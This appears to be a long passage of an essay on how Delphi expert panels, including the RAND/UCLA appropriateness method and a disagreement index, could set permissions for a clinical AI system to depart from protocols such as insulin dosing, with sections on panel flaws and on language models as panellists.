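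Legion's pilot should still be in its first year. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) reported Legion's agreement on 8 April, which suggests that the term will end in spring 2027. Nolla began offering prescriptions on 5 October, and its pilot runs for a year unless the state extends it. The state announced its agreement with August AI the same day, and the company needs written approval before it can reduce physician review. No results seem to have appeared yet for any of the three companies.

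## How a Delphi panel decides which departures are acceptable

A hospital that wants to let a clinical AI system depart from care protocols must decide which departures are acceptable, usually without a trial that covers the exact situation. Utah has not had to make this decision because its renewal pilots do not allow departures. In medicine, a Delphi panel often settles such questions. Its members are experts who rate written statements anonymously, see how the rest of the group answered, and rate the statements again. The panel only advises, so the departures it accepts are not permitted until the hospital adopts its verdict.

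### Origins at RAND and the move into medicine

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the late 1940s and early 1950s. In an early exercise, the mathematician Olaf Helmer and his colleague Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the seven were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. The project was classified, and the first journal account, Dalkey and Helmer's *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), appeared years later. It describes a series of detailed questionnaires with controlled feedback between them, meant to produce the most reliable consensus of the group.

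Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that answers differing widely in the first round usually moved closer together in later ones. Convergence alone does not show that the answers became more accurate. In *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) judged the method unreliable.

In the 1980s RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) adapted Delphi to measure how often patients had operations they did not need, and later how often they missed ones they did need. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) explains that randomised trials were not enough for this because they often do not exist, or lack the detail to cover the range of patients doctors see. For example, a trial might show that an insulin protocol works well on average but include too few patients with failing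 kidneys and rapidly falling glucose to show what to do for them.

Some evidence suggests that such panels can anticipate the results of trials. In 1984, a panel rated the reasons for performing carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear a narrowed artery in the neck, when only one randomised trial of it existed. According to Fitch and colleagues, six more trials over the next 14 years confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 groups of patients and contradicted none. Those groups accounted for only about 30 per cent of the operations surgeons performed, so many of the ratings remained untested.

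Researchers have also used Delphi to write guidance on clinical AI. DECIDE-AI is a checklist of what to report when clinicians first try an AI decision aid, and FUTURE-AI is a set of recommendations for developing and using trustworthy AI in health care. Neither is specific enough for a hospital to decide whether a particular system may give less insulin than its protocol prescribes. A panel would have to rate that departure separately, and it could follow the established procedure for rating treatments.

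### Choosing the panellists

RAND's early medical panels had nine members. Fitch and colleagues recommend seven to 15, enough for a range of backgrounds but few enough for everyone to join the discussion. They suggest asking specialist societies for nominations, then choosing people who are respected in their field, have no conflict of interest, and work in different regions and kinds of practice. They also advise leaving out highly domineering people and those with rigid views on the subject.

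The mix of specialities on a panel affects the result. Doctors who perform a procedure tend to rate it highest, followed by doctors in related specialities and then primary care doctors. According to *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023), Helmer had doubts about "extreme specialists" and preferred experts with broad knowledge who could consider the bigger picture. Some panels now include patients as well.

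A panel on insulin might include diabetes specialists, intensive care doctors, pharmacists and the nurses who run the infusions. It would also need to know how the software behaves when a glucose reading is late or wrong. The maker's engineers can explain this, but they should not vote on what their own product may do.

### Drafting the statements

The organisers first review the evidence and send the same summary to every panellist. Fitch and colleagues estimate that this takes at least six months of work if there is no earlier review. The organisers also list the situations the panel will rate, each describing one group of patients. The list should cover most patients likely to turn up, without placing any patient in two groups. Patients within a group should be similar enough for one rating to suit them all.

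Such lists grow quickly. An insulin panel might distinguish three bands of current glucose, three speeds at which glucose is falling, patients who are eating from those who are not, and normal from poor kidney function, which makes 36 groups (3 × 3 × 2 × 2). If the panel considers three sizes of dose reduction for each group, it has 108 statements to rate. Lists for real operations have ranged from about 200 to more than 3,000 situations, and Fitch and colleagues consider anything over 2,000 hard to manage.

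Every term needs a definition, because panellists may otherwise picture different patients when rating the same item, without realising it. One member might take "falling fast" to mean 2 mmol/L an hour and another 5. Much of the work in a Delphi study goes into problems like this. In *Developing a medication safety self-assessment tool for high-alert medications in community pharmacies*, Koleva, Währn and colleagues (2025) adapted an American checklist for Finnish pharmacies, covering insulin and other drugs that do serious harm when used in error. In the first round, their experts wrote 715 comments on 152 items. They mostly asked the researchers to clarify wording, add content, or split items that contained more than one statement. The researchers revised 97 of the items before the next round.

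### Rating, feedback and further rounds

Each panellist rates the statements alone and may explain their ratings. The organisers then send everyone an anonymous summary of the group's ratings and comments. Khodyakov and colleagues write that anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with a senior colleague, makes it easier to express an unpopular opinion, and lets people change their minds without losing face.

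Panellists compare their own answers with the summary and rate the statements again. The early version that Olaf Helmer described in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) used four questionnaires. Anyone whose answer fell outside the middle half of the group's answers had to defend or reconsider it. Most studies now use two or three rounds. With more, panellists drop out, and some who disagree may change their answers just to finish.

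The organisers should decide in advance when to stop. They may set a fixed number of rounds, or continue until the panel reaches consensus or the answers stop changing. Answers can stop changing while the panel remains split. Soong, Poots and Bell (2016), in *Finding consensus on frailty assessment in acute care through Delphi method*, asked British experts how many signs of frailty hospital staff could reliably measure in each patient. The most common answer was five, but in both rounds a smaller group said ten or more. Only six people took part in both rounds, so the same split appeared in two largely different groups. Soong and colleagues suggest that some experts had a quick screening test in mind and others a full assessment. A third round would probably not have resolved this difference.

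### Consensus thresholds

A consensus threshold is the share of panellists who must agree before a statement is accepted. There is no standard figure. Koleva and colleagues used 70 per cent, although they give the usual range as 75 to 85 per cent. Soong and colleagues required more than 80 per cent.

In a small panel, the share of votes needed for consensus can be higher than the stated threshold. Ho, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Management of CAR-T cell therapy in patients with multiple myeloma*, set the threshold at 70 per cent for a panel of eight Australian blood specialists. Five of eight votes is 62.5 per cent and six is 75 per cent, so the effective threshold was 75 per cent. One vote can also decide the result in a larger panel. In the frailty study, 33 of 41 experts (80.5 per cent) considered incontinence a useful sign, and it would have failed with 32.

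The organisers of a Delphi panel can choose not to follow its threshold. In the second round of the Finnish study, 19 items fell short of 70 per cent. The researchers removed eight, merged one with another item, and kept the other ten in modified form because they considered them desirable. This does little harm in a checklist that pharmacies use to review their own safety. If the statements were permissions for an AI system to depart from a protocol, people who wanted a permission could restore it after the panel had refused it, which would make the vote pointless.

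### The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method

The RAND/UCLA method is the best-known medical version of Delphi. Panellists first rate every situation at home. They then meet for a day or two under an experienced moderator, discuss the situations on which they differed, and individually rate every situation again. The meeting makes the process less anonymous than the original Delphi, but it helps the panel tell real disagreements from those caused by a misread definition. The moderator does not push for consensus, because the aim is to find out where the experts agree.

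Panellists rate each treatment on a scale from 1, meaning that the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits, to 9, meaning the opposite. A 5 can mean that harms and benefits are about equal or that the panellist cannot judge. A treatment is appropriate if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm by enough to make it worth doing, regardless of cost. Panellists should imagine an average patient treated by an average doctor in an average hospital.

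The median, the middle rating when all the ratings stand in order, then determines the class:

- **Appropriate:** a median of 7 to 9, without disagreement.
- **Uncertain:** a median of 4 to 6, or any median with disagreement.
- **Inappropriate:** a median of 1 to 3, without disagreement.

In the classic test, a nine-member panel is divided if at least three members give a rating from 1 to 3 and at least three give a rating from 7 to 9. The threshold is four at each end for panels of 11 to 13, and five for panels of 14 to 16.

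A treatment is appropriate if a doctor may reasonably give it, even if an alternative is also reasonable. A panel that finds a reduced insulin dose appropriate should therefore also rate the protocol's dose, which may be appropriate too. If the panel rates both as appropriate, the hospital can let the system choose between them. If it rates only the reduced dose as appropriate, the hospital should change the protocol.

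Some panels add another round to ask whether an appropriate treatment is also necessary. A treatment is necessary if it has a reasonable chance of giving the patient a benefit that is not small, and if not offering it would be improper care. If a departure met this standard, the system ought to propose it, so a rule that merely allowed the departure would be too weak.

### The disagreement index

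The classic test has awkward steps. A panel of eight and a panel of ten both need three members at each end, though three is a much larger share of eight. It also treats a 3 and a 4 as quite different and a 4 and a 6 as the same. Researchers at the Carlos III Health Institute in Madrid developed a measure that works for a panel of any size. Written as a single number, it is the disagreement index:

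D = (P₇₀ − P₃₀) / (2.35 + 1.5 × |(P₃₀ + P₇₀)/2 − 5|)

P₃₀ and P₇₀ are the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings, so the top line is the width of the middle 40 per cent. The bottom line is the width at which the panel counts as divided. It starts at 2.35 and grows as the midpoint of that middle 40 per cent moves away from 5, the centre of the scale. When ratings spread evenly around 5, some experts are for the treatment and others are against it, so a small spread is enough to show division. When most ratings lie towards one end, the same spread may only mean that some experts are more enthusiastic than others.

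A panel counts as divided if D is above 1. Fitch and colleagues check whether the first quantity is larger than the second instead of dividing them, which gives the same result. The Madrid team chose 2.35 and 1.5 only because these values best reproduced the results of the classic test. In a first check on 5,566 situations from six sets of ratings, the two tests gave different results in 96, or fewer than 2 per cent.

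A panel can be divided even when its median looks decisive. *Worked example of the RAND appropriateness method* gives 28 scores with a median of 2, a 30th percentile of 2 and a 70th percentile of 6. The spread between the two percentiles is 4 and the limit is 3.85, so D, the ratio of spread to limit, is about 1.04. The panel had therefore not reached consensus, although the median alone would have suggested a clear rejection.

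### Nine experts rate an insulin departure

Suppose nine experts rate the statement "the system may give less insulin than the protocol prescribes when glucose is falling fast". Their ratings, from lowest to highest, are 2, 3, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9.

The median is 7, just inside the appropriate range. Seven of the nine members, or 78 per cent, rated the statement 7 or more, so it meets a 75 per cent threshold but not an 80 per cent one. The 30th percentile is 7 and the 70th is 8, so the spread is 1. Their midpoint, 7.5, is 2.5 from the centre of the scale, so the limit is 2.35 + 1.5 × 2.5 = 6.1. D, the spread divided by the limit, is 1/6.1, or about 0.16, so the panel counts as united. The classic test gives the same result, because only two members gave a rating from 1 to 3.

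But two of the nine experts think the departure is inappropriate. The table shows what happens if a third expert, and then a fourth, changes their rating from 7 to 3.

| Ratings | Median | Share rating 7 or more | Classic test | Disagreement index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 78% | United | 0.16 |
| 2, 3, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 67% | Divided | 0.79 |
| 2, 3, 3, 3, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 56% | Divided | 1.61 |

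The median stays at 7 throughout, so a hospital committee should never see only that figure. With three opponents, the two tests produce different results. The organisers have to choose their test before they see the ratings, otherwise they could pick the one that produces the result they want.

The index also doesn't measure how strongly a small minority objects. In a panel of nine, the 30th percentile lies between the third and fourth lowest ratings, so D would still be 0.16 if the two opponents had both rated the departure 1. Their written reasons may matter more than their scores. For example, one may be a nurse who has seen the glucose sensor give false low readings, which could lead the system to cut insulin for patients who need it. The other seven may not have thought of that.

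### Turning an accepted statement into a rule

Before software can follow the insulin statement, someone has to turn it into a rule with a trigger, a permitted action, a limit and an expiry date. The figures in this example only illustrate the rule's format and are not clinical advice.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Glucose has fallen by more than 3 mmol/L in the past hour, and a second reading confirms it |
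| Permitted action | Reduce the infusion by up to 30% below the protocol's rate |
| Limit | Never stop the infusion; after two reductions in six hours, call the prescriber |
| Expiry date | After 12 months, or sooner if the maker updates the system or the hospital revises the protocol |

Most of these details are new decisions. Nine experts may agree about glucose that is "falling fast" but disagree about whether that means 3 mmol/L an hour. The Australian panel had this problem with CAR-T therapy, in which doctors modify a patient's own immune cells to attack a cancer. Its members agreed on many of the factors that should decide who receives the treatment, but often not on the numbers. They agreed on both a cut-off and a time for the heart test. They agreed when to test the lungs, but not what to measure or what result was good enough. They also agreed which blood tests to use for the liver,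 but not when to do them or which results should rule a patient out.

A doctor can follow a recommendation to check that the liver is healthy enough, but a program needs a numerical cutoff. If the panel has not supplied one, a programmer or a hospital committee will, and the rule will seem to have more expert support than it does. The safest remedy is to have the panel rate the finished rule instead of the original recommendation.

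The panel agreed that the system may reduce the dose, which also allows it to keep to the protocol for a patient who has just eaten. An autonomous system could make that choice, but an executing system would reduce the dose every time the trigger occurred. For an executing system, the panel would therefore need to approve an instruction to reduce the dose, not just permission. Once the hospital writes that instruction into the protocol, following it is no longer a departure.

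Simplifying the results loses information too. RAND researchers turned a panel's ratings of 2,332 situations for hysterectomy, the removal of the womb, into flow charts that doctors could use. An advisory panel reduced the situations to 102. In the chart for one kind of abnormal bleeding, each path ended with the patient classed as a possible or an inappropriate candidate, or with a referral to another chart. A doctor following it could not see whether the experts had been nearly unanimous. A Swiss website for back surgery kept more detail, showing how many panellists had chosen each rating alongside summaries of the research. A hospital could likewise store the votes and the dissenters' reasons with the rule, where the clinician deciding on an override can read them.

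Fitch and colleagues meant panel results to be recommendations, and warned that deciding on an operation from them alone would be wrong and sometimes harmful. An advisory system fits that intention, but an executing or autonomous system may apply the rule to a patient very different from the average one the panel imagined. The limit and the call to the prescriber have to compensate for this.

Ratings need an expiry date because they reflect the evidence and technology of their time. Fitch and colleagues also wanted doctors to be free to depart from the recommendations if they gave a reason. They proposed collecting the reasons on a central website, where reviewers could correct mistaken ones and add common exceptions to the recommendations. A hospital could treat overrides of its insulin rule the same way. If nurses often stop the reduction in patients who have just started tube feeding,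 the next panel should rate those patients separately.

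## Where Delphi consensus goes wrong, and what can be done about it

A hospital that lets an AI system depart from a care protocol on a Delphi panel's advice assumes that the experts' agreement is good evidence. That agreement is sometimes weaker evidence than it looks, because it can depend on the threshold for consensus, who took part, or how the organisers worded the statements. Some of these faults are easy to correct, but others limit what software should do based on a panel's verdict alone.

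### Arbitrary thresholds

Organisers of Delphi studies have a lot of freedom in deciding how much agreement counts as consensus. *Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014) examined a random sample of 100 Delphi studies from 2000 to 2009. Of these, 98 claimed to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it, 64 of them in advance. In total, 86 studies reported that their panel had reached consensus, but only 42 of those had set a threshold beforehand. In the other 44, the organisers could have decided what counted as agreement after seeing the answers.

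Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 health studies published between 2018 and 2021 and found that consensus thresholds still ranged from 40 to 100 per cent, with a median of 75 per cent, the same as in the earlier sample. The rating scale also affects how much consensus a study finds. They describe an experiment by Lange and colleagues that compared three-, five- and nine-point scales using the same 75 per cent cut-off. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, partly because the number of points that counted as agreement differed between scales.

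The choice of thresholds can change which items reach consensus. For *Expert consensus on relevant risk predictors for the occurrence of osteoporotic fractures*, Bodmer, Häuselmann and colleagues (2019) asked 11 experts to rate 36 possible predictors from 1 to 10. A predictor passed if its median rating was at least 7 and its interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the ratings, was at most 2. Nine predictors passed. Two more, poor physical function in nursing home patients and certain medicines in older adults, would have passed if the team had allowed a range of 3. The researchers call their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary", and they published every median and range so that readers could try others.

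The usual remedy is to fix the agreement threshold before the first round. This stops organisers from choosing the number that gives the answer they want, but the number may still be wrong. A hospital committee should therefore also see the results at neighbouring thresholds. If a departure passes at 70 per cent but fails at 75, calling it a "consensus" overstates its support.

### Whether a second panel would agree

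The best test of reliability is to give the same questions to several panels. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, tested the RAND/UCLA method this way for hysterectomy and coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart. For each procedure they formed three panels of nine, choosing members at random from specialist societies' nominations while keeping a mix of disciplines. The panels independently rated identical scenarios.

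| | Coronary revascularisation | Hysterectomy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between panels on which uses were inappropriate | 94–96% | 70–88% |
| Agreement between panels on which uses were necessary | 92–93% | Not assessed |
| Kappa for inappropriate use | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Kappa for necessary use | 0.83 | Not assessed |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. For two panels it is:

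κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of scenarios on which the panels agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each panel uses each class. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the panels agree only as often as they would by chance.

Two panels can agree on 95 per cent of scenarios and still have a kappa of only about 0.5. Suppose each panel rates the same 200 scenarios and finds 10 inappropriate, but only five of these are the same. They agree on 190 scenarios, or 95 per cent. By chance they would agree on 90.5 per cent (0.95² + 0.05²), because both panels accept nearly everything. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. Despite the high percentage, each panel rejected five scenarios that the other accepted. If these scenarios were departures from protocol by an AI system, a hospital that consulted only one panel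 would permit five that the other would have refused.

Shekelle's team then applied each panel's criteria to real patients. The proportion of operations classed as inappropriate varied by 100 per cent, so the proportion under one panel's criteria could apparently be twice that under another's. The proportion classed as necessary varied by only 20 per cent. The researchers concluded that the criteria might be useful for comparing populations but should not be used alone to direct the care of individual patients.

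Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues (2012), including Shekelle, reached a more favourable conclusion in a later review of the methodological studies, *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity*. The two verdicts are compatible because the review was about measuring overuse and underuse of surgery. Criteria from an overly strict panel can still show which of two regions performs more doubtful operations, since the same strictness applies to both. An executing system would apply the criteria to one patient at a time, which Shekelle's team warned against.

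A hospital could convene a second, independent panel and permit only the departures that both accept. This roughly doubles the experts' work and will block some good departures. A second panel makes most sense for departures that a system would carry out without a clinician's approval. But it mainly protects against an unlucky choice of members. If the whole specialty holds a mistaken belief, both panels will probably share it.

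### Who sits on the panel

Doctors tend to favour the procedures they perform, so the organisers of a Delphi panel can influence its verdict by choosing whom to invite. Panellists' jobs and seniority can matter as much as their specialties. Muñoz Olivar, Gómez Quintero and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators for palliative care integration in primary health care*, had 23 Colombian experts rate possible measures of how well local services provide palliative care. The team scored each expert on professional recognition, experience, education and publications, then classed the 16 with higher scores as "strategic" and the other seven as "operational".

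The strategic experts gave more weight to policy and training, and the operational experts to services, money and results for patients. Only four of the 18 measures on the final list were among both groups' favourites. Muñoz Olivar and colleagues warn that pooling the ratings can mask such differences.

A measure needed high ratings from 70 per cent of the panel, which meant 17 of the 23 experts, so the 16 strategic experts needed only one of the seven others to agree with them. This arithmetic supports the argument, but the evidence for the split between the two groups is weaker, since seven people are a small group and the researchers devised the scoring system themselves.

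A more varied panel is the obvious answer, although Schifano and Niederberger report that mixed panels reach consensus on fewer points than uniform ones. That is acceptable if the extra disagreement is real. They also warn that the largest professional group can dominate a pooled result. For a permission, the hospital could require a majority within each profession as well as overall, so that ten doctors could not outvote the three nurses who will have to stop the pump when something goes wrong.

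Patients or others with experience of the condition sat on about a quarter of the panels in Schifano and Niederberger's review, but being on a panel does not guarantee influence. One patient among 15 members barely changes the percentage who agree, and some researchers suspect that patients take less account of other groups' feedback than professionals do. Patients are most useful on questions that only they can answer, such as whether they would accept extra blood tests at night to have fewer episodes of low blood sugar. The organisers should put such questions to several patients and report their answers separately.

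### Conformity and dropout

Delphi panellists are anonymous, but they still see what the majority thinks. The psychologists Bolger and Wright concluded that social and psychological pressures remain a strong cause of changes of opinion in Delphi studies, as reported in *Identification of Response Options to Artisanal and Small-Scale Gold Mining* (Basu, Phipps and colleagues, 2015). The final ratings don't show whether an expert moved towards the group because someone gave a good reason or simply because most of the others disagreed.

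Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment by Barrios and colleagues in which panellists were more likely to move towards the group when the feedback showed more than 75 per cent agreement. Since 75 per cent is also the median consensus threshold in the health studies, a statement that just passes in one round may gain support in the next without any new argument. Barrios and colleagues also saw signs that some panellists deliberately voted against the majority when agreement was below the consensus level.

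Conformity affects some measures of consensus more than others. *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research* (Birko, Dove and Özdemir, 2015) simulated a three-round Delphi 1,000 times, varied how readily the experts conformed, and scored each index's dependence on conformity from 0 to 1. Seven of the nine indices scored between 0.200 and 0.504, while the interquartile range scored only 0.083. However, it was the most sensitive to the number of panellists, at 0.396. The disagreement index is also based on the spread of the ratings, so it may share both properties, though the study did not test it.

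Agreement can also rise because panellists drop out. Suppose 14 of 20 panellists accept a departure from protocol. Agreement is 70 per cent, which fails a 75 per cent threshold. If two of the six who rejected it don't return for the next round and nobody changes their mind, agreement rises to 14 out of 18, or 78 per cent, and the departure passes. In the health studies, the median panel size fell from 31 in the first round to 26 in the last. These figures don't show whether dissenters were more likely to leave, so organisers should compare the early ratings of panellists who left with those of panellists who stayed.

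Many practitioners recommend feeding back the panellists' reasons as well as their scores, so that experts have arguments to consider when they change position. The evidence on feedback is mixed. Brookes and colleagues found that agreement between professional groups increased when panellists saw each group's answers separately, but a randomised study by MacLennan and colleagues did not confirm this. In another randomised experiment, experts changed their ratings less often if they could see their own previous answer, but this had no detectable effect on the final consensus. Reasons also need careful handling, because an organiser who summarises them can leave out the awkward ones. Of the health studies, 62 per cent did not report how the written answers were analysed.

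A simple precaution is to keep the first-round ratings and ask everyone who changes a rating to say why. If support for departing from an insulin protocol rises from 60 to 85 per cent after a pharmacist points out a relevant trial, the increase is informative. If nobody offers a reason, the first-round figure is the better guide to what the experts independently believe.

### Statements that everyone can accept

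Panels often agree on a general principle because each member can interpret it to suit their own practice. One example comes from a single vote of 23 knee surgeons at a meeting, not a Delphi study. In *APKASS 2024 consensus statement on anterior cruciate ligament reconstruction, Part I*, Wang, Hoshino and colleagues (2026) asked the surgeons how to treat children who had torn a major knee ligament. Eighteen of them (78.3 per cent) wanted decisions made case by case, which passed the 75 per cent threshold.

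The agreement on "case by case" had covered several different positions, and it disappeared when the questions became specific. On first treatment, 60.9 per cent of respondents would begin without surgery but consider an early operation in selected cases, 21.7 per cent preferred early surgery, and 17.4 per cent would avoid surgery altogether. Asked when to operate, only 34.8 per cent chose the most popular answer, which was after six to 12 weeks of rehabilitation.

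A vague statement may be the most honest one available when evidence is thin, and it does little harm in a guideline because a surgeon will apply it. It is dangerous as a permission for software. A panel would probably endorse the statement that a system "may depart from the protocol when clinically appropriate", but the developers would then have to decide what is appropriate. Short, concrete statements are safer. Schifano and Niederberger cite a finding that longer and more abstract statements make judgement harder and draw more moderate ratings. The organisers can also test the wording by giving panellists ten patient cases and asking whether the statement permits the departure in each. Panellists who accept the statement but sort the cases differently have agreed on its wording but not on what it permits.

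### Experts who know the disease but not the software

Experienced specialists can agree on something that nobody has verified. Engelman, Fuller and Steer (2018), in *Consensus criteria for the diagnosis of scabies*, ran four Delphi rounds with an international panel. Of the 28 people in the last round, 25 were dermatologists and 25 had at least ten years' experience with the disease. At least 89 per cent of them agreed with each part of the criteria. But there was no adequate reference test to check the criteria against, and Engelman and colleagues warned that expert opinion might not match diagnostic accuracy. They called for researchers to validate the criteria in different settings.

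Members of a Delphi panel on clinical AI may have treated thousands of patients with diabetes without ever seeing how a dosing program behaves when a sensor fails. As Basu and colleagues note, critics have long complained that organisers equate "expert" with professional qualifications and overlook people with direct experience. For an AI system, the people with that experience may be the nurses who respond to its alarms and the technicians who investigate its faults.

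The wording of a statement can hide the gap between a patient's condition and what the sensor reports. Doctors might accept that a system should give less insulin "when glucose is falling fast", but hesitate if the wording were "when the sensor reports that glucose is falling fast", because the sensor may be wrong. The panel should rate the second version because it describes what the software will respond to.

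The panel should also see a log of the system's failures in testing, including cases with late, missing and false data. Members can then rate what the system should do in each case. If the maker has no such log, the panel can still judge whether the departure suits the disease, but it cannot judge whether the system will depart at the right time.

### Sackman's critique and the experimental defence

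Harold Sackman, a psychologist at RAND, made the most sweeping attack on Delphi in his 1975 book *Delphi Critique*, which expanded his earlier report. He compared Delphi with the professional standards for psychological tests and questionnaires and found that it fell short because organisers chose experts loosely, wrote ambiguous questions and seldom measured reliability. He also objected to two features that supporters considered strengths, arguing that anonymity meant no expert had to answer for a careless opinion and that controlled feedback replaced open argument with pressure to converge. He wanted governments and companies to stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had shown it to be sound.

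Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed such experiments in 1999. In most of the studies, Delphi groups judged more accurately than ordinary discussion groups, and their judgements were also more accurate than the simple average of judgements from people who had no contact with one another. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured methods. This answers part of Sackman's case, because if a hospital is going to consult experts anyway, a Delphi panel is probably better than an unstructured committee meeting.

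Rowe and Wright themselves recognised limits to this defence. Many of the experiments tested students on questions with known answers, such as general knowledge, because researchers need a correct answer to measure accuracy, whereas a hospital consults specialists when nobody knows the answer. The experiments also measured average accuracy over many questions, which is little guide to whether any single verdict is right. Sackman's demand for reliability testing therefore remains reasonable, and Shekelle's parallel panels are the kind of test he wanted.

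### Published dissent and reporting standards

Organisers often drop statements that fail to reach consensus, which makes the panel look more united than it was. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults*, a British study published in July 2026, took a better approach. It required 85 per cent agreement, sent statements with 70 to 85 per cent to a further round, and reported any that still failed as areas of divergence. A hospital can do the same by attaching the minority's reasons to each permission. This takes almost no effort and helps clinicians at the bedside know what to watch for, but it does not settle what the system may do when the panel is divided.

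Two reporting standards are meant to make such details routine. CREDES, available since 2017, was written for Delphi studies in palliative care. Under the *CREDES Criteria*, authors should explain how they designed the rounds and processed answers between rounds, how the panel reached consensus, and what they did when it didn't. ACCORD, the ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document, covers consensus methods in biomedicine more broadly. *Existing guidance on reporting of consensus methodology* (van Zuuren, Logullo and colleagues, 2022) describes a literature search for items to include in ACCORD.

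Reporting standards only help if people follow them. When Schifano and Niederberger screened 490 papers, all published after CREDES appeared, they could not tell in 40 per cent of cases whether the study had the basic features of a Delphi or how it defined consensus. Following CREDES also doesn't repair a flawed study. Muñoz Olivar and colleagues followed it, yet they attribute 13 of the chosen measures to the strategic experts in their results section and ten in their discussion. A hospital should still look for problems in a panel's work when the checklist is complete, and use the checklist to help find them.

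### Language models as panellists

Human panels are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to replace the experts with language models. Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues (2026), in *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, repeated a Delphi study on the future of AI in pathology. The 24 human experts had reached consensus on 141 of 180 questions, or 78 per cent. In 2024 the researchers asked three models (ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3) the same questions five times each, at three settings of temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. Every combination of model and temperature reached consensus on more questions than the human experts had.

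This result is weak evidence in the models' favour. Most of the questions concerned pathology in 2030, so nobody yet knows which answers were right. Asking one model five times is also more like asking one pathologist five times than consulting five, and Pantanowitz and colleagues acknowledge that repeated answers are not independent expert opinions.

*The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) offers better evidence that a model can predict what experts will agree on. Google's Gemini, restricted to evidence published before each study, matched the direction of the experts' consensus on 84 per cent of 32 items from six earlier studies. It also matched a new panel of sleep specialists on 95 per cent of items about insomnia. But a model trained on the medical literature should do well where the literature points clearly in one direction, and a hospital needs a panel mostly for departures the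 literature does not cover.

Developers usually try to create variety by giving each copy of a model a different persona. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), models fill every role, including the mediator's, and personas stand in for the varied expertise of a human panel. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a panel of 50 "virtual experts" with 40 roles, such as economist and policy analyst, all played by copies of GPT-4o-mini. A persona can change what a model emphasises, but every copy has the same training and so probably many of the same gaps.

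Shared errors make a large panel much less informative. If n panellists are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, their average is only as precise as that of this many independent panellists:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of 50 virtual experts had a correlation of 0.5, the panel would be equivalent to about two independent experts. Nine human experts with a correlation of 0.1 would be equivalent to five. These correlations are illustrative. Human experts also share errors, since they read the same journals and may have trained in the same hospitals, but they have at least treated different patients.

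A recent experiment suggests that the problem is real. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took records of 100 human groups discussing a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. He gave each person's initial answer to a separate copy of a DeepSeek model, then let the copies discuss the puzzle. In the 45 groups where every human had spoken, 51 per cent of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85 per cent of the model groups in ordinary chat mode and 96 per cent in reasoning mode.

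Much of this agreement was on wrong answers. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with ordinary words, groups in reasoning mode still agreed 99 per cent of the time, but 74 per cent of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. Giving the copies different starting answers did not keep their final answers different. In reasoning mode, only 17 per cent of final answers on the original puzzle matched the copy's starting answer. On that version, 91 per cent of reasoning groups agreed even when the copies could not see one another's messages, so the agreement did not depend on discussion, though many of those answers were probably correct.

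The experiment used one puzzle and an open discussion, and a Delphi panel on insulin would work differently. A second model, Qwen3-14B, also agreed more often than people did, though less often than DeepSeek. Newer models may reason better, but that alone would not make their remaining errors independent.

A panel of language models is particularly risky if it uses the same model as the clinical system, or models trained on similar text. The system might propose departing from a protocol because it learned an outdated guideline in training, and the models on the panel might approve for the same reason. Hospitals should therefore not count language models' votes towards a consensus threshold. The models could still help the organisers before the experts vote, by pointing out ambiguous wording or suggesting objections for the human panellists to consider.

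## What disagreement among experts should do to the permission

Even a well-run Delphi panel may remain divided over whether an AI system should depart from a care protocol. A disagreement index above 1 shows that the experts differ, but not why. The hospital needs to know why, because new evidence can settle some disputes, while others require a clearer question or a decision by the patient. It also needs a rule for what the system may do in the meantime, and the main candidate rules often lead to opposite decisions.

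### Facts, values, descriptions and noise

Some disagreements are about facts. Two diabetes specialists may both want to prevent serious harm, but disagree about how many patients would suffer it if the system gave less insulin than the protocol prescribes. Better data could show which of them is right, so the hospital should look for that data or collect it.

Other experts agree on the likely results but value them differently. Less insulin may mean fewer dangerous lows but more days of high glucose, and specialists may disagree about whether this is a good trade. No trial can settle that disagreement. If the consequences fall on one patient, that patient's priorities should carry the most weight.

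Experts may also disagree because they are picturing different patients, one who is eating and another who is fasting. The dispute may disappear once the organisers rewrite the statement or split the patients into two groups.

Some disagreement is only noise, meaning variation with no reason behind it. The same expert might rate a departure 6 on Monday and 8 on Friday. Averaging more ratings reduces this noise, and noise alone is not a reason to restrict the system.

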